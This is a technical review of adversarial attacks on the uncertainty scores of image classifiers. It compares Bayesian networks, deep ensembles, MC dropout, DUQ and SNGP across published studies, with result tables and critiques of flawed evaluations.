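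## Do the uncertainty scores survive an attacker who targets them?

The scores usually don't survive. An attacker who has the weights and knows the score can make wrong answers and unfamiliar images look more certain than ordinary ones, often by changing each pixel by only a few intensity levels. Published attacks have badly damaged the scores of deep ensembles, MC dropout, DUQ and SNGP. Which method resists best is much less clear, because the studies had different aims and did not attack every method equally hard. None of them tested SWAG.

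Attacks on uncertainty have four main aims:

| Aim | Harm |
|---|---|
| A wrong class with low uncertainty | The system acts on a wrong answer that the detector should have stopped |
| An OOD input that looks familiar | The system classifies something that belongs to none of its classes |
| An ordinary input that looks strange | People waste time reviewing inputs that needed no review |
| Misleading confidence with the predicted class unchanged | Accuracy looks normal, but wrong answers rank above right ones |

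Only the first aim requires the predicted class to change. The others can therefore succeed with smaller changes than an ordinary attack needs.

### A wrong class with low uncertainty

Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published detectors in 2017. One of them, from *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, relies on the variance of predictions across dropout passes. According to *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, it had caught 96% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images while flagging only 1% of normal ones. Carlini and Wagner searched for images that the network misclassified with low variance, and they succeeded 98% of the time. But they needed notably large changes to the images, so the detector did make the attack harder.

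An attacker who wants low variance as well as a misclassification has to change the image more, because variance, like entropy, peaks around the point where the class flips. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* found that when an attack keeps the first misclassified image it finds, the model is often fairly uncertain about that image. Testing a detector only against such attacks will therefore overestimate how well it works.

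Gaussian processes are vulnerable too, which matters for SNGP because its output layer approximates one. In 2018, Grosse and co-workers attacked a Gaussian process classifier, aiming for more than 95% confidence in a wrong class and no more uncertainty than on the original image. Feng and colleagues credit them as the first to show that an attacker can defeat Bayesian detection of adversarial examples.

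### Three tasks for Bayesian networks

Feng and colleagues tested whether Bayesian networks can correctly classify attacked images, detect them, and detect images from unfamiliar classes. Their attacker had full access to the model and could draw samples from its posterior. They compared HMC, MC dropout, variational inference with independent Gaussians, and function-space variational inference. The last method fits a distribution over the functions a network computes rather than over its weights, and had previously given the best uncertainty estimates on images.

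The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on FashionMNIST, on a scale of 0 to 1, and by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy after 40 attack steps. Before the attack, every network was at least 99% accurate on MNIST, 92% on FashionMNIST and 93% on CIFAR-10.

| Method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.6% | 6.7% | – |
| MC dropout | 0.5% | 5.4% | 4.2% |
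| Variational, independent Gaussians | 0.6% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| Variational, function space | 0.6% | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| Ordinary network | 1.1% | 8.0% | 4.7% |

No Bayesian method was clearly more robust than an ordinary network, and HMC did slightly worse than one on both datasets.

To test detection, Feng and colleagues compared the attack that targets only the class with one that targets the class and then the uncertainty. They again averaged accuracy over all rejection rates, using a test set that was half clean and half attacked, so random rejection scores about 50% and the worst possible detector scores 12.5%.

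| Method | MNIST, class only | MNIST, class and uncertainty | FashionMNIST, class only | FashionMNIST, class and uncertainty | CIFAR-10, class only | CIFAR-10, class and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 63.2% | 60.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% | – | – |
| MC dropout | 24.6% | 27.3% | 31.9% | 28.9% | 22.9% | 19.7% |
| Variational, independent Gaussians | 35.3% | 20.3% | 30.7% | 24.9% | 19.8% | 19.9% |
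| Variational, function space | 38.8% | 17.5% | 30.9% | 24.2% | 20.8% | 20.1% |

Targeting the uncertainty scores often reduced detection performance only slightly further, because the simpler attack had already pushed most detectors well below chance. The largest additional drop was for function-space inference on MNIST.

HMC's 60.2% on MNIST under attack is still better than random rejection, so Feng and colleagues go too far when they describe all the methods as failing. They leave open whether larger HMC networks would be more robust.

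It is also unclear how well their HMC samples represent the posterior. The run in their appendix takes 20 steps per sample, while Izmailov and colleagues needed about 70,000 gradient computations per sample. The appendix run reached about 96% accuracy on MNIST, below the 99.3% in the main results, so the main run may have used other settings.

### What went wrong in earlier claims of robustness

Carbone and colleagues, and later Bortolussi and colleagues, reported that Bayesian networks withstand gradient attacks almost completely. Feng and colleagues examined the published code and found three faults. First, the code averaged the gradients of the sampled networks' separate losses instead of taking the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. Second, very large logits caused numerical problems that made many gradients exactly zero, so they gave the attack no direction. Third, the code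 applied softmax twice, as in Smith and Gal's experiment with cats and dogs.

The first fault can have a large effect. Suppose an attack has reduced one sampled network's probability for the correct class to 0.01, while another network still gives it 0.98. If each probability is a logistic function of a score, the loss of the averaged prediction gives the other network's score about twice as much weight as the fooled network's. Averaging the separate losses instead gives the fooled network's score about 50 times as much weight as the other's, so nearly all of the attack's effort goes into a network it has already fooled.

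After fixing the faults, Feng and colleagues repeated the MNIST test with a limit of 0.3:

| Network and attack | Reported accuracy | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| HMC, one step | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| HMC, 40 steps | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational, one step | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Variational, 40 steps | 93.8% | 0.1% |

Bortolussi and colleagues reported the 86.4% for HMC at a smaller limit of 0.1, which this table does not cover. But Feng and colleagues also tried smaller limits with their own networks and found no marked advantage for Bayesian ones.

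Jiaru Zhang and co-workers proposed a penalty meant to make Bayesian networks more robust. In their evaluation, they computed each attack step on a single randomly sampled network, although the prediction averages many. They also set the size of each step to 10,000, when the whole change could be at most 0.3. Every step therefore pushed each pixel to one end of its allowed range, and no step could refine the one before. With both problems fixed, accuracy on MNIST with changes limited to 0.16 fell from 11.4% to 4.2%.

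These mistakes all weaken the attack and make the defence look stronger. Feng and colleagues recommend checking whether the gradients vanish, and raising the limit to see whether the model fails. If it never fails, the attack is probably flawed.

Some of the earlier claims still hold. Feng and colleagues do not dispute the proof that off-manifold gradients cancel in infinitely wide Bayesian networks, but they observe that it does not seem to describe the networks people train. Their results also suggest that HMC detects better under attack than approximations that need less computation. Two other positive reports from 2021 had no public code, so nobody has been able to check them in the same way.

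### OOD inputs that look familiar

For the third task, Feng and colleagues mixed ordinary images with an equal number of unfamiliar ones from another dataset, and attacked only the unfamiliar ones. They counted every answer to an unfamiliar image as wrong. For an MC dropout network trained on CIFAR-10, the average accuracy over all rejection rates was 77.5% when the unfamiliar images were unaltered house numbers. A one-step attack reduced it only to 75.3%, but a 40-step attack reduced it to 15.3%.

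Results for the variational methods were similar. Across all three datasets, every method except HMC ended between 15% and 21%, so the detectors rejected nearly all the ordinary images before the unfamiliar ones. HMC ended at 47% on MNIST and 45% on FashionMNIST, slightly worse than random rejection.

Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, attacked deep ensembles, DUQ, DUE and SNGP. Their attacker knew the weights and increased the model's confidence in the class it already predicted. They trained small networks on MNIST and tested them on notMNIST (letters in various fonts) with a perturbation limit of 0.1. They also trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on images of house numbers, with perturbation limits from 0.016 (about 4/255) to 0.063 (about 16/255). The system rejected any image on which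 its confidence was below 0.9.

The table gives the share of OOD images rejected. The adversarially trained ensemble is the variant that trained with the larger perturbations.

| Method | Attack steps | notMNIST, unaltered | notMNIST, limit 0.1 | House numbers, unaltered | House numbers, limit 0.016 | House numbers, limit 0.063 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 1 | 44% | 26% | 53% | 43% | 76% |
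| Adversarially trained ensemble | 1 | 65% | 52% | 98% | 90% | 70% |
| DUQ | 10 | 98% | 78% | 100% | 72% | 4% |
| DUE | 10 | 69% | 1% | 95% | 81% | 82% |
| SNGP | 10 | 80% | 17% | 90% | 2% | 0% |

Under attack, SNGP lost almost all of its ability to detect images of house numbers, although it is among the better detectors of unaltered ones. Its usual spectral bounds are too loose to rule out this failure. DUE lost almost all of its detection ability on notMNIST but little on house numbers. DUQ did fairly well against small changes but failed against large ones.

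The ensembles seem to lose the least detection performance, but they faced a much weaker attack. Zeng and colleagues used only a one-step attack because the adversarially trained ensemble had trained on one-step attacks. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that one step can barely affect a detector that 40 steps would ruin.

The last column also shows that the attack on the ordinary ensemble was weak. A larger limit allows every change that a smaller one does, so a competent attack can never do worse when the limit is raised. But the ensemble rejected more house numbers at a limit of 0.063 than at 0.016 or with no alteration. DUE's figures hardly changed as the limit grew, so its apparent resistance on house numbers may also reflect a weak attack.

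The comparison has two further problems. Zeng and colleagues do not report how many ordinary images each method rejected at the 0.9 threshold, so a high rejection rate may partly reflect a tendency to reject images of any kind. They also rescaled outputs that were not probabilities so that they sum to 1, which removes DUQ's important ability to show that no class fits an image. For example, if DUQ's kernel value is 0.002 for one class and 0.00001 for each of the other nine, no class fits, but after rescaling the first class has a confidence of 0.96 and the system accepts the image.

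*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* reached the opposite conclusion about ensembles, calling its ensemble the least robust method it tested and MC dropout the most robust. The paper attacked a five-network ensemble with 150 steps. On CIFAR-10 images, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, the attack reduced the variance of the ensemble's predictions to about 0.000001. The variance remained about a hundred times higher for a network trained with dropout. On a mixture of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, both methods eventually rejected familiar images before attacked unfamiliar ones as the limit grew.

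Dropout's randomness may explain part of that difference. An ensemble's five members are fixed, so the attacker optimises against the same networks the defender will use. Dropout draws new masks for the final prediction, so the attacker has to find a change that works for masks it has not seen. The paper suggests that a larger ensemble might resist better.

The same study found that even small changes to OOD images quickly damaged DUQ's uncertainty estimates, but that larger changes did not ruin them completely. It attributes this to the difficulty of moving unfamiliar images very close to a centroid. But the attack on DUQ took only ten steps of 0.001, so it could change a pixel by at most 0.01 (about 2.6/255) and could not have used most of an 8/255 limit.

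### Ordinary inputs that look strange

An attacker can also make a detector useless by triggering false alarms. If a hospital sends uncertain scans to a doctor, an attacker who raises the uncertainty of ordinary scans can overload the doctor without changing any of the model's diagnoses.

In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) trained a Bayesian network on MNIST by variational inference, then altered images to raise its predictive entropy on digits and lower it on notMNIST letters. The letters usually had higher entropy before the attack, but changes with an L2 norm of 0.5 nearly removed the difference. The attacks also sharply reduced the accuracy of a system that kept only the images the network was most certain about, at every threshold.

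An L2 change of 0.5 is small, about 4.6 intensity levels per pixel on a 28 × 28 image. Carlini and Wagner needed about four times as much to change the class of a digit, though on a different network. Arce and colleagues found it easier to raise the entropy of digits than to lower the entropy of letters. This seems natural, because moving an image towards a decision boundary makes the network uncertain, whereas making it certain about a letter requires strong evidence for one digit. Their network had only two hidden layers of ten units each, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger classifiers.

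They also tried to raise uncertainty in Bayesian linear regression, where the variance of a prediction has a simple form:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) = x^\top \Lambda^{-1} x + \sigma^2$$

Here σ² is the noise in the data, and Λ grows with the amount of training data. Because σ² is fixed, the attacker has little to gain with 1,000 training points. With only ten points, the first term matters more, but the attacker has to move the input far from the data to increase it.

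SNGP's variance has nearly the same form but is applied to features instead of inputs, so the regression result suggests that SNGP's main weakness is in the layers before the output layer.

### Misleading confidence with the class unchanged

In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) designed an attack that makes a model less confident when it is right and more confident when it is wrong. The attack never changes the predicted class, so someone who monitors only accuracy would not notice the attack. The attacker needs to know the correct labels or estimate them with another good model.

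They measured the error rate among the images a system accepts, averaged over every possible acceptance rate. If the overall error rate is r, a useless score that ranks images at random gives r. The worst possible score ranks every wrong answer first, so the error rate is 100% until the system accepts a share r of the images. After that it is r divided by the accepted share c. The average is then

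$$r + \int_r^1 \frac{r}{c}\,dc = r\left(1 + \ln\frac{1}{r}\right)$$

One ResNet-50 on ImageNet has an error rate of 24%, so ranking its predictions at random gives an average of 24%, and the worst possible ranking gives 58%. The table shows the averages measured when the attacker knew the network's weights.

| Model | Unaltered | Limit 0.0005 | Limit 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 7.0% | 26.9% | 55.5% |
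| Three ResNet-50s | 6.5% | 17.7% | 53.3% |
| Five ResNet-50s | 6.4% | 15.5% | 52.3% |
| Ten ResNet-50s | 6.3% | 13.4% | 51.1% |
| One MobileNetV2, softmax | 9.0% | 37.7% | 62.5% |
| The same MobileNetV2, 30 dropout passes | 9.5% | 34.3% | 62.3% |

At the smaller limit, an ensemble of ten still ranked images much better than chance, while the single network did worse than chance. MC dropout gave hardly any protection. At the larger limit, every model's ranking was close to the worst possible. Averaging therefore makes the scores harder to attack, but only within a narrow range of attack strengths.

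A limit of 0.0005 is about an eighth of one intensity level. Ordinary image files store whole levels, so rounding would erase such a change unless the attacker could feed numbers directly to the model. The larger limit is about 1.3 levels.

Galil and El-Yaniv also used the variance of MC dropout's predictions as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. For MobileNetV2, the average error rose from 12.0% to 37.1% at the smaller limit and 62.4% at the larger, so this score was no safer. Attacking the network's softmax confidence with dropout switched off damaged this score more than attacking the variance directly did.

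Hiding the weights from an attacker only partly protects the uncertainty scores. In Galil and El-Yaniv's black-box test, the attacker could see only the predicted labels and computed the attack on substitute networks. At a perturbation limit of 0.005, this raised the average error of an ensemble of five ResNet-50s from 6.4% to 18.2% when the substitutes had other architectures, and to 27.9% when they were also ResNet-50s. Random ranking would have given 22%, so the confidence score ranked predictions worse than chance when the attacker guessed the right architecture.

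### Does adversarial training protect the scores?

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, argue that networks trained to resist ordinary attacks also give more secure uncertainty estimates. They measure the uncertainty span, which is the range between the lowest and highest entropy an attacker can give a prediction within the attack limit.

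With two classes, entropy is highest on the decision boundary, so a network that keeps an attacker from reaching the boundary also keeps the attacker from reaching maximum entropy.

The lower end needs a calculation. Let z be the true probability of class A for some input, and α the probability that the network predicts. Ordinary training on unlimited data gives α = z. Now suppose an attacker can always shift the predicted probability by β in the harmful direction. Adversarial training then minimises

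$$-z\log(\alpha - \beta) - (1-z)\log(1 - \alpha - \beta)$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z - 1)$$

If z is 0.9 and β is 0.2, the network predicts 0.74 instead of 0.9, and its entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.57 nats. Ledda and colleagues conclude that an attacker who wants low uncertainty must now reduce it by more.

The algebra is right, but a higher starting point isn't enough to support the conclusion. The same attacker can shift 0.74 up to 0.94, which is more confident than the ordinary network was before any attack. The protection has to come from a small β, so adversarial training must limit how far an attacker can move the prediction. This is plausible for robust networks, but the theorem takes β as given.

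The theory also assumes enough data to remove all epistemic uncertainty, so it does not cover OOD inputs, where the training data do not determine the prediction. And a detector does not benefit if uncertainty rises by a similar amount for every image.

Ledda and colleagues tested 15 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers and 8 ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. They tried both to raise and to lower each model's entropy, with perturbation limits of 8/255 and 4/255, and also tried to make digits and new CIFAR-100 classes look familiar. They report that the models gave more trustworthy uncertainty estimates under these attacks without any special defence. The published version also includes a model that labels every pixel of an image. All the classifiers were single networks scored by softmax entropy, so the study does not show that adversarial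 training would protect mutual information, DUQ's kernel or SNGP's variance.

Galil and El-Yaniv had concluded in their supplement that standard adversarial training gives no significant protection. They compared an ordinary EfficientNet-B0, a compact image classifier, with one trained by AdvProp, a form of adversarial training designed to improve ordinary accuracy. The averages are again error rates among accepted images when the attacker knows the weights:

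| Training | Unaltered | Limit 0.00005 | Limit 0.0005 | Limit 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.9% | 8.1% | 29.2% | 55.3% |
| AdvProp | 7.3% | 7.9% | 14.5% | 57.0% |

Their conclusion is too pessimistic about the middle limit, where AdvProp halved the error, although AdvProp did not help at the largest limit. One model trained mainly for accuracy is also weak evidence about the 23 robust models that Ledda and colleagues tested. Both results can be true if adversarial training protects confidence only up to some attack strength, which depends on how the network was trained.

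The results for Zeng and colleagues' two adversarially trained ensembles fit this reading, although the attack used was weak. The stronger ensemble rejected 98% of unaltered house-number images, 90% of those attacked at the smallest perturbation limit and 70% at the largest. Much of its lead over the ordinary ensemble existed before the attack, as one would expect if adversarial training makes a network less confident in general.

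A certified detector could avoid the problem of weak attacks because it comes with a proof that no change within the limit can produce a confident prediction on a given OOD image. Bitterwolf et al. developed certified OOD detection in 2020, and Meinke et al. extended it in 2021. Zeng et al. note that this work mainly concerns ordinary ReLU classifiers, so it does not provide such guarantees for DUQ, DUE or SNGP.
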